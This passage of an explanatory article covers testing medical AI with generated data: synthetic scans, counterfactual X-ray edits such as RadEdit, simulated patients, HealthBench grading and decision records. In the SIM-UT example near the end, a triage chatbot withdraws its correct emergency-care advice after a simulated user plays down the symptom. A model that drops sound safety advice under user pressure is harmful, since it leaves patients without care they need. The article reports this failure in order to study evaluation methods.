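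Tushar and Rubin looked for the reason by placing the same generated nodule in scans from different datasets. The models' accuracy depended more on the nodule for the questions about presence and size, but more on the surrounding scan for the question about lobes. The generator may therefore have reproduced nodules well enough to rank the models, but not the surrounding anatomy that marks the boundaries between lobes. A Fréchet distance did not reveal this problem, because by that measure the generated scans as a whole were as close to real ones as real datasets typically were to each other.

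The good results for presence and size also have limits. Three of the four ways of showing the slices marked the nodule only if there was one, so a model could answer correctly by noticing the mark. On plain slices, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.653, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For size, only two of the five models did much better than always giving the same answer, so ranking the models mainly meant determining which of those two was better. Hospitals more often have to choose among several good models with similar scores, which would be harder to rank.

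Combining the models did not solve the lobe problem. Tushar and Rubin used a weighted vote, giving more weight to models that had been more accurate on generated scans. With outlined nodules, this raised the score on real scans from 0.57 to 0.62. That was still far below BiomedCLIP's 0.77, because the weights were based on generated scans and were too low for BiomedCLIP.

### Estimating performance in small groups

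When real test data are scarce, an imperfect estimate from generated cases can be more accurate than one from the real data. If a model's accuracy in a group of patients is 80% and the test set includes only ten of them, the standard error is almost 13 percentage points. An estimate from generated cases that is typically wrong by 5 points would be better. With about 64 real patients, the two estimates would be equally accurate, and with more, the estimate from real data would be more accurate.

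van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, developed a method called 3S Testing for such cases. They train a generator on the whole real test set, have it produce many records for the small group, and run the clinical model on those. The generator can help because it learns relationships from all the patients and applies them to the few in the group. The same step can introduce errors if the group really is different.

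The researchers tested the method on five medical and financial datasets, comparing its estimates with results on a large held-out set of real records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as Black men, the average error was 11.9 points with generated records and 20.3 with the real test set alone. This is a clear improvement, but a 12-point error could still make a model that is 80% accurate appear 68% or 92% accurate. Using the generated records alongside the real ones, rather than in their place, almost always helped.

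To estimate the uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and measure how much their results differ. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than conventional ones but contained the true value more often. But generators of the same kind trained on the same records may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the estimate look more certain than it is.

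The method can also predict how a model will perform in a new population. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on American cancer patients, then estimated how the models would perform on British patients. They took a few characteristics from the British patients, such as age, and had the generator fill in the rest as it would for Americans. The resulting estimates ranked the models correctly and were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 for estimates from the American test set.

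This corrects the mix error but assumes there is no difficulty error. It works if a British patient of a given age resembles an American of the same age in everything else that affects the model's performance. If British doctors diagnose the cancer later, for example, the generated patients will be too healthy. Van Breugel and colleagues say that users have to judge such assumptions themselves, and that the method can fail with only a handful of real records to learn from.

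### Anchoring the estimate with real cases

A more cautious approach is to measure the difficulty error on a random sample of real patients and subtract it. For medical devices, Sizikova and colleagues expect the main evidence of safety and effectiveness to keep coming from real patients, and they say that methods for combining generated data with small patient test sets need more research. Generated twins like those in the NodMAISI study could help, because developers can compare a model's result on each real case with its result on the generated version.

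Suppose model A has a sensitivity of 0.945 on 10,000 generated cases with the right mix. The developers also have 400 real patients with collapsed lungs and a generated twin for each. Model A detects 378 of the twins but 362 of the real cases, so testing on generated cases inflates its sensitivity by 16/400, or 0.04. The corrected sensitivity is 0.945 − 0.04 = 0.905.

The developers could also have ignored the generated cases and used the 362 out of 400 directly, which gives the same 0.905. The correction's advantage is precision, which depends on how often the model gives the same result for a patient and that patient's twin. If the results agree in 94% of pairs, the standard error falls from 0.015 to 0.012, as if there were about 570 real patients instead of 400. If they agree in fewer than about 91%, the corrected estimate is less precise than using the 400 patients alone, no matter how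 many cases the developers generate.

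## Editing real images to test for specific failures

Developers can also deliberately change one feature in a generated copy of a patient's X-ray and leave the rest alone. If the classifier's score changes, the cause must be that feature or traces of the editing. Researchers call the edited image a counterfactual because it shows how the same X-ray might have looked if that feature were different.

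To find out whether a classifier detects collapsed lungs or only the chest drains that often accompany them, developers can erase the collapse from an image and leave the drain. The classifier should then stop reporting a collapsed lung, but will continue if it relies on the drain. Developers can also remove the drain and leave the collapse, to test whether the classifier would miss untreated patients.

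### The procedure

Developers first have to name the shortcut they suspect, since an edit tests only the feature it changes. They also have to find images that contain that feature. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain detector on a labelled subset. The detector's AUROC was only 0.84 on 60 test images, so the study kept only the X-rays with very high or very low scores.

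Next, developers outline the area that has to change and the area that must not, and run the editor. They check whether the requested change is there, whether anything else has changed, and whether the result still looks like a real X-ray. *MedEBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) scores these three qualities separately and reports that editing models sometimes focus on the wrong part of the anatomy.

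Software can help check edited images, but different programs give different results. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used an editor to add or remove fluid around the lung. Its success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six classifiers, although its ranking against other editors was largely consistent.

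Finally, developers compare the clinical model's results on each original image and its edited version. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of 200 X-rays that show a collapsed lung with a drain, but only 120 after the drains are edited out. It might have stopped flagging 65 X-rays and started flagging 5 others. Developers should report both of these numbers, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score.

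### RadEdit

*RadEdit*, by Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, introduced an influential version of this test in 2024. The Microsoft-led team trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to simulate three kinds of shift between a clinical model's training data and its future patients.

An acquisition shift is a change of hospital, scanner or imaging protocol. In one study, researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so it could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. They then erased the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 images but kept features of the source, such as the letters that mark left and right.

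A manifestation shift is a change in how a disease appears, including what appears alongside it. To test for this, the researchers edited images to remove signs of a collapsed lung while keeping the drain. The real test set had only 16 images showing a drain without a collapsed lung, whereas editing produced 628.

A population shift is a change in the patients themselves. To simulate one, the researchers edited healthy X-rays to show fluid in the lungs (oedema), pacemakers or patches of dense lung tissue (consolidation), then used the edited images to test models that outline the lungs.

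Earlier editors were unsuitable for these tests. LANCE follows a text prompt without a mask. When prompted to remove a collapsed lung, it could also remove the drain, because its diffusion model had learned that the two go together. A classifier that relied on drains would then correctly predict no collapse and pass the test. DiffEdit selects the area to edit automatically, but it often included the drain and missed part of the collapse. Its masks had a Dice score of only 0.18 against manual outlines.

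RadEdit uses two masks. The diffusion model follows the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" inside the edit mask, which covers the collapse. The program restores the original content at every denoising step inside the keep mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the image can change slightly so that the edit blends in. Software then discards edits that did not change the image in the way the text describes.

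For each task, the researchers compared a model trained on biased or narrow data with one trained on data that made the shortcut less useful or included more kinds of abnormality.

| Edit | Measure | First model, real images | First model, edited images | Second model, real images | Second model, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed | Accuracy | 99.1% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
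| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept | Accuracy | 93.3% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Oedema added | Dice | 0.974 | 0.938 | 0.955 | 0.939 |
| Pacemaker added | Dice | 0.974 | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.873 |
| Consolidation added | Dice | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.955 | 0.881 |

None of the edited images in the collapsed-lung test should show the disease, so an accuracy of 17.9% means the first classifier still labelled 82% of them as positive. Its 93.3% accuracy on the real test set is not directly comparable, because that set contains both sick and healthy patients. A more informative comparison is with the second classifier, which labelled only 18% of the same edited images as positive.

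The second models also help show that the editor did not spoil the images. If many collapsed lungs had remained visible, the second classifier should have reported them too. This argument is strong for COVID-19, where the second model did about as well on edited images as on real ones. It is weaker for pacemakers, where the second model's Dice score fell by 0.082, two thirds as much as the first model's. Pacemakers do hide part of the lung, but the researchers also suspect that some outlines no longer matched the edited images. An artefact could also affect only one model, since the two classifiers differ in design as well as training.

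### Better editors and a planted shortcut

Newer editors make fewer unwanted changes. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, trained an editor that learns which part of the image to change. Two readers judged 240 edits without knowing which editor had made them. They accepted 93.3% of the new editor's images and 82.1% of those from the researchers' own rerun of RadEdit. They found unwanted changes in 1.7% of the new editor's images and 7.1% of RadEdit's. In a larger set, the new editor preserved medical devices in 476 of 480 images. All the X-rays came from one source, so the editor may do worse on X-rays from other sources.

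Cooke and colleagues used their editor, RoentMod, to add diseases to normal X-rays. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although the study included no real ones for comparison. When the team ran four existing models on such images, adding one disease also raised the scores for others. Two of the models tended to predict oedema whatever the edit. The models may treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. But RoentMod often adds an enlarged heart or oedema that nobody requested, so some of the higher scores may be correct.

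Xing and colleagues tested the method by planting a shortcut of known strength. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lung on ten versions of a dataset, in which the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) predicted the disease with increasing strength. They then edited the test images to switch the apparent direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted shortcut to 47% with the strongest, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

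Editing artefacts probably do not explain the rise, because the editor was the same throughout and only the classifiers' training differed, but they could explain part of the initial 11%. Flipping, shifting or recolouring the images produced no similar rise, so the classifiers had not become more sensitive to image changes in general.

### The Nano Banana tests

In their 2026 study of Nano Banana, Peng and colleagues also used it to edit real images. They first removed side markers, labels and other annotations from 200 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia. The AUROC of Eva-X, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, was 0.965 before the edit and 0.967 after.

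Visible markers therefore did little to help Eva-X rank these patients. The test does not rule out other shortcuts, such as tubes or the patient's position. The scores may also have shifted without changing the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

The researchers then added a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar from an old infection, to the normal X-rays only. AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.957, and the average probability that Eva-X assigned to "normal" fell from 0.754 to 0.721. Either the granuloma or the editing itself may have caused these drops, since only the normal images were edited. The marker test can't show which, because the researchers edited both groups in that test, and an artefact that raised every image's pneumonia score equally would have left the AUROC unchanged.

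The largest reported effect came from photographs of the back of the eye. Peng and colleagues added a tessellated pattern, in which deeper blood vessels show through the retina, to images of seven diseases. They then tested VisionFM, the eye model they had used as a comparison for retinal detachment. For central serous chorioretinopathy, in which fluid collects under the retina, a moderate pattern reduced the average probability of the correct disease from 0.996 to 0.822, while a mild pattern left it unchanged. The moderate pattern also reduced the probability for preretinal haemorrhage from 0.983 to 0.857, but most of the other reported probabilities hardly changed.

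An average of 0.822 could mean that VisionFM became slightly less confident about every photograph, or that it failed completely on a few. An expert rated 45 photographs with the pattern. If the researchers made only these, each disease had about six, and confidence falling to zero on one photograph would lower that disease's average from 0.996 to 0.83.

The expert gave the patterned photographs an average of 4.56 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible photograph may no longer show the disease clearly. If the moderate pattern obscured the fluid, VisionFM's lower confidence was appropriate. The result shows that the edit affected VisionFM's confidence for some diseases. It does not show that the model had been using the background as a shortcut.

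General-purpose editors also need checking because they may change the wrong part of an image. *MieDB-100k* (2026) tested editors including Nano Banana Pro and found that all except its own had trouble locating the anatomy they were asked to edit.

### Control edits

If a model's prediction changes after an editor removes a feature from an image, the cause may be the editing process rather than the missing feature. The simplest control is to have the editor reproduce the image without changing its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied this control to 500 examples with everyday photographs. The model's answers shifted much less after these reproductions than after the editor removed an object.

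In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) erased lesions such as polyps and tumours from 219 images. As a stricter control, they made a second copy of each image and used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. They then asked models whether the lesion was present.

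The score is the share of erased images on which a model answers "absent" or refers the case, minus the same share for the control images. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. The same subtraction works for the drain example. If the classifier flags 170 of the 200 X-rays after a control edit and 120 after the drains are erased, editing alone eliminates 10 alarms and removing the drains eliminates another 50.

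Nine commercial models recognised between 83% and 89% of the lesions in the original images, but still reported 41% to 62% of them after erasure. Some of these reports may have been correct, because specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they checked. The models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on the accepted 20, so incomplete erasure is probably not the main explanation.

Expert checks can also find damage that a control edit misses. Removing a drain from an image might erase the thin line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung, while a control edit elsewhere in the chest would leave that line intact. A radiologist who doesn't know which images are edited should therefore check that the collapse is still visible.

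Models can also learn to pass an editing test without improving on unedited images. Gurram and colleagues trained a model on erased and control images, and it scored 0.76 on edited images from other patients. It scored only 0.24 on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, the same as before this training. Each pair came from one patient, with a polyp in view in one frame and not in the other. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still detected medical devices after an editor had removed them. Retraining on edited images fixed this, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the editor's traces. Xing and colleagues reduced this risk by using one generator for training and another for testing.

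### Why the failure rate does not apply to a hospital

Developers choose which images to edit, so the mix of cases in an edited test set deliberately differs from the mix seen in practice. A test set generated from scratch can also have the wrong mix, though by accident. Images with a drain but no collapsed lung make up about 1% of the dataset that Pérez-García and colleagues edited. If the first classifier raised false alarms on 82% of these images, this would add false alarms on only 0.8% of all X-rays. On a ward where 20% of patients have a drain and a lung that has re-expanded, the figure would be 16%. An editing test doesn't measure how common these cases are at a particular hospital.

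The 82% may also be wrong for real patients with drains. Their lungs may still show fluid or scarring after treatment, but the prompt asked for an X-ray with no acute disease. The software filter could also have removed some of the harder cases. The 16 real X-rays with a drain and no collapse are too few to measure the rate precisely, but they could reveal a large error. If the true rate were 82%, the classifier would have about a 0.4% chance of flagging eight or fewer of them.

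## Testing clinical language models with simulated patients and written cases

A language model that advises patients has to learn their symptoms through conversation. Developers often test this with generated consultations. They begin with a written case, or vignette, which gives the patient's symptoms, history and correct diagnosis. Another language model plays the patient and reveals the case in conversation, and a third, the grader, often marks the result. Errors in the case, the simulated patient or the grader can all distort the score.

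### How the case, the patient and the grader can fail

A test case may be labelled with the wrong answer. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests whether models recognise dangerous conditions, using generated cases from the DDXPlus dataset. It originally classified a case as urgent if any of its three most likely diagnoses was severe. Clinicians then noticed that some answers the test had marked wrong looked clinically right, and the company changed the rule after auditing 150 cases.

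The format of the question matters too. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes this to the exam-like test, which made the model choose from four options and did not let it ask questions. Whatever the cause, the 51.6% comes from exam-style questions, and the rate in conversations with patients could be higher or lower.

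A simulated patient is given the details of the case and may recite them. For example, when asked what is wrong, a simulated patient with a collapsed lung might report sudden, sharp pain on one side and shortness of breath, while a real patient might say he pulled a muscle at the gym and mention the breathlessness only if asked. According to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), oversharing and too little variety are the most common problems with simulated patients.

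Simulated patients who overshare favour models that ask too few questions. Suppose model A makes the right diagnosis in 95% of cases if the patient volunteers the breathlessness and in 40% if not. Model B asks more questions, and its figures are 90% and 80%. If 90% of simulated patients volunteer the symptom, both models score about 89%. If only 40% of real patients do, A scores 62% and B scores 84%. Other generated test sets have the same wrong-mix error when they contain too many typical collapsed lungs.

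A grader can reverse a ranking if it is more lenient towards one model. Suppose model A's answers meet 60% of the marking criteria and model B's meet 55%. The grader correctly credits 90% of the criteria each model meets. It also wrongly credits 10% of those A misses and 25% of those B misses, perhaps because B writes more confidently. A then scores 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58, and B scores 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.61.

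### People using language models for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, compared simulated users directly with people. The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

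The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

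Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. When people used the same models, fewer than 34.5% of responses in each group named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% had the right course of action. The control group did about as well as these groups on the course of action, but had significantly higher odds (1.76 times) of naming a relevant condition.

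| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In the last row, information was lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full text. Participants then left it out of their answers in at least half of those cases. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct. A test that grades only what the model tells a simulated patient would miss the second loss.

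Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

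The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages don't describe current models, which may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and real symptoms might make people more careful or more confused.

### What the simulated users got wrong

Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o to test whether a simulation would have predicted these results. They prompted it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations with each model about each scenario, 300 in all, and answered the same two questions as the participants.

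The simulated users chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations, compared with 43.0% for all human participants, including the control group. They named a relevant condition in 60.7%, compared with less than 34.5% for each group of people using a model. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

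A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. The researchers fitted a line predicting people's accuracy on each scenario from the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users was also 10 points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulation had no predictive value. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01 ± 0.34, −0.17 ± 0.29 and −0.01 ± 0.51, respectively.

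Models' scores on exam questions did not predict people's results either. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

These results are strong evidence against this particular simulator, which was a short prompt given to a 2024 model. A prompt cannot remove GPT-4o's medical knowledge, which the model used both to describe the symptoms and to make the final choice. The slopes are also imprecise, because each is based on only ten scenarios. They compare scenarios rather than models, and the study can't show whether simulated users would have picked the best of the three models, because people did about equally badly with all of them.

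### Simulated patients are too alike

Newer models still produce patients who vary too little. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A person who has six symptoms nearly every day and no others scores 18, and so does a person who has all nine on more than half the days. The models nearly always produced something like the second pattern.

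The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total scores, depending on the model and the questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals between 15 and 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while models gave that answer to at most 4.5%. In a study of injured students, healthy students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with equal scores. The highest ratio for any model playing a patient was 0.37.

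The paper explains the lack of variety with an information budget. Let Π be the description the model receives and X its answers to the questions X₁, X₂ and so on. Then

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σₖ H(Xₖ | Π)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. I(Π; X) is the information from the description that reaches the answers, and the sum is the randomness left in each answer once the description is fixed. A description that names only one of four severities contains at most 2 bits, so nearly all other variety must come from randomness. Increasing the randomness makes the answers differ more but doesn't reproduce the way real symptoms occur together.

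Because the simulated patients are so alike, an interviewing model that assumed every depressed patient had every symptom would make almost no mistakes when tested on them. Their stated severity is also unreliable. Models told to simulate mild depression had a median score of 12, although the mild range ends at 9, so an interviewer who assessed them correctly would be marked wrong. In simulated interviews, an assessment model placed only a quarter of these patients in their stated range. When each simulated patient was given a real person's symptom profile to put into words, the assessment model placed about half correctly, and half to two thirds of the missing variety returned.

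Another remedy is to build the simulator from real conversations. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a simulator that controls clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right only 55% of the time. The researchers also tested four language models using five kinds of simulated patient and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. They found that communication style could significantly change the urgency the models assigned to a case. As with a visual Turing test for X-rays, seeming realistic doesn't show that the simulator predicts a model's performance with patients.

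### When simulation partly predicted real results

Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE had done well in simulated consultations with trained actors before researchers tested it with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic describe their problem to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. For the 98 patients who kept their appointment, the researchers established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%).

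Only some results from the simulations were repeated with patients. Doctors rated AMIE's conversations even more highly than in an earlier study with actors, although that study had used an older model. But patients gave lower ratings than the actors had, especially for trust, and fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. An actor has no private information at stake, which may be why this problem did not appear in the simulation.

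AMIE had also made better diagnoses than primary care doctors in the simulations, but in the clinic the difference was not significant, and the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. This comparison is only a limited test of the simulation, because the doctors in the simulations could only type, whereas those in the clinic could examine the patient and read AMIE's conversation beforehand.

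The study therefore supports using simulations with human actors to judge conversation quality in a fairly easy population. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and every patient needed a computer and knew a doctor was watching. It doesn't show that patients played by a language model would have predicted the same results.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests models on written conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI made the benchmark's 5,000 conversations partly by generating them and partly by having people try to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so an average score doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The 262 physicians who took part had practised in 60 countries.

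Each HealthBench conversation stops at a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Any question it asks goes unanswered, so HealthBench can reward a model for asking about a missing symptom but can't show whether it would have reached the right diagnosis after receiving the answer.

Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in total. A criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets.

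OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its decisions with those of physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the same 29,511 judgements, each made by two to five physicians. Gemma's agreement with the physicians had an F1 score of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians' agreement with each other.

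Matching physicians is a low standard if they often disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that neither the criterion nor the physician explained 81.8% of the variation in their judgements. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study can't separate inconsistency from the effect of the case. The comparison of graders with physicians also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, and graders may do better or worse on the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

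Rubrics also have gaps, since physicians can't anticipate every error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false statements into replies and had three graders score both versions on HealthBench's rubrics. All three agreed on how the versions compared for only about 38% of the pairs. For 8.8%, one grader found the original better, one found it worse, and one found the two equal.

The choice of grader also shifts scores. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, a stricter grader lowered every model's score and changed some rankings. *MeditronFO* found that the shift depends on the type of criterion, so developers can't correct for it by adding a constant. They should compare models only under the same grader.

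*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, takes more precautions. Its developers compared candidate graders with physicians on 997 criteria before choosing one. When a tested model and the grader come from the same developer, the paper also reports the model's rank under a second grader, in case the first favours such models. On a small set of English conversations, agreement between the graders and physicians scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the 0.728 among physicians. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new grader, or a grader used on new cases, will agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other.

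### Validating a patient simulator

Developers should first collect real conversations from the setting where they will use the model, and keep some of them out of the data used to build the simulator. They can then compare real and simulated patients on four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Share of relevant facts the patient gives at once, later without prompting, only when asked, or never |
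| Vocabulary | Medical terms, vague descriptions and length of messages |
| Errors | Forgotten drugs, wrong dates and contradictions |
| Persistence | Number of messages, repeated questions and objections to advice |

The difference between two groups of real patients provides the baseline, as it does for images. If 40% of one group and 46% of the other volunteer the most important symptom, a simulator in which 90% do so is clearly wrong. Developers also need to compare the spread of each behaviour. If real patients disclose half the facts on average, a simulator in which every patient discloses half matches that average but leaves out the patients who say very little or a great deal.

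*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) replayed the clinician's side of 21 recorded consultations to simulated patients, so that each faced the same questions as the human patient, and compared 1,095 pairs of answers. However, the human patients were actors, and a recorded clinician can't follow up on an unexpected answer, so this method works best alongside free conversations.

The next check is whether the simulated patient stays faithful to the case. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which uses real records from general practice, two senior physicians audited 32 conversations. They judged whether each message from the patient agreed with the record and whether a real patient could have said it. They also judged whether each simulated patient kept to its assigned personality, such as vague or disoriented.

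Simulated patients are harder to keep faithful to the case when developers make them less cooperative. *VeriSim* (2026) deliberately makes patients communicate badly, and its evaluators found no invented symptoms or contradictions of the case in 93.3% of the conversations they checked. In the other 6.7%, a model could receive a lower score for responding correctly to a symptom that wasn't in the case. Developers should therefore specify in advance which facts a patient may forget or get wrong, and count any other departure from the case as a simulator error.

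The patient simulator should not have access to the marking criteria or the tested model's private reasoning. *ResidencyRL* (2026) withholds both from the simulator so that it can't accidentally confirm the diagnosis the tested model is considering. If another language model checks the transcripts, developers have to validate that model against experts too. *PatientHub* (2026) cites earlier work in which such a model's ratings of simulated patients agreed only weakly with experts' ratings, or even reversed them.

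Finally, developers need to compare how several models perform with simulated patients and with real users. If 45% of users make the right decision with one model and 40% with another, a study needs about 1,500 users per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 60% and 40%, about 95 users per model are enough. A small study can therefore show that a simulator distinguishes good models from bad ones, but not that it can tell which of two similar models is better.

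Simulators built only to find failures don't need this last comparison, because one plausible conversation can be enough to reveal a fault. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users of a triage chatbot played down their symptoms. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user made light of the symptom without giving any new information.

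## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and reporting it

Before checking generated data, developers need to write down what results would justify using the data. If they choose the standard after seeing the results, they can usually find one that the data meet.

### A decision record

The record begins with the intended use. Digital Health CRC's *Evaluating Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Health Data*, part of an Australian framework, lists planning a study, developing software and building a predictive model as separate uses that each need their own test. For the collapsed-lung classifier, the intended use might be to alert doctors in one hospital's emergency department to adults who may have the condition.

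The next step is to state a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "Adding 2,000 generated X-rays to 2,000 real ones helps the classifier find more collapsed lungs in this department." The claim "The generated X-rays are realistic" is too vague to test.

Developers then set a limit for each check, preferably in terms of harm to patients. If the department sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity means four more missed cases. Doctors can judge whether that is tolerable, which they could hardly do for an FID of 20.

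They should also name a result that would make them reject the new version no matter how good the other results are. Here, they agree not to deploy it unless the test rules out a loss of more than two points among patients without a chest drain.

Finally, they set aside data from real patients for one last test and don't use it until every other choice is final. If they instead tried 20 versions of the classifier on these patients, and none were truly better than the old one, each would still have a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would.

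Ortuño and colleagues recommend generating several datasets and discarding any that fail "clinical unit tests", which check whether the data reproduce known medical facts. This is sensible, but developers should finish discarding datasets before the final test and record how many they rejected.

The numbers in the following record are illustrative, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Claim | Check | Limit | Result | Decision |
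|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test patient reached the generator or classifier | Compare patient identifiers at every stage | 0 shared patients | 0 | Accept |
| The hospital can share the generated images | Experts inspect the 200 images closest to training images | 0 copies | 3 copies | Reject |
| Images labelled "collapsed lung" show one | Radiologists read 300 images without seeing the labels | Whole interval above 90% | 97% (94% to 98%) | Accept |
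| The classifier finds more collapsed lungs | Compare sensitivity with real-only training in 400 real patients | Whole interval above 0 | +5 points (+2 to +8) | Accept |
| It is no worse for patients without a drain | Same comparison in the 150 without a drain | Interval excludes a loss above 2 points | +1 point (−4 to +7) | Not shown |
| It raises no more false alarms | Compare false alarm rates in 2,000 real patients without a collapsed lung | Interval excludes a rise above 1 point | +0.2 points (−0.4 to +0.8) | Accept |

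The hospital should keep the old classifier, despite the new one's significant overall improvement. The new one finds 20 more of the 400 collapsed lungs, but 18 of those are in patients with drains, whose doctors already know about the collapse. It may still help patients without drains. If the true gain among them equals the measured gain, a new test would need about 750 such patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than two points.

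The three copied patients are a reason not to share the images, but they don't invalidate the sensitivity results, because the generator wasn't trained on any test patient's data. A single overall grade would have mixed up whether to share the images with whether the results are valid.

### The dispute over fixed limits

Some researchers want limits that apply to every study. Ortuño and colleagues, for example, accepted their diabetes data because AUROC fell by less than 5%, a maximum that van Breugel and colleagues suggested in a 2024 review. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, give three example limits for health records: a 10% divergence from the real distribution, a 5% drop in sensitivity for under-represented groups, and a 1% risk that someone re-identifies a patient.

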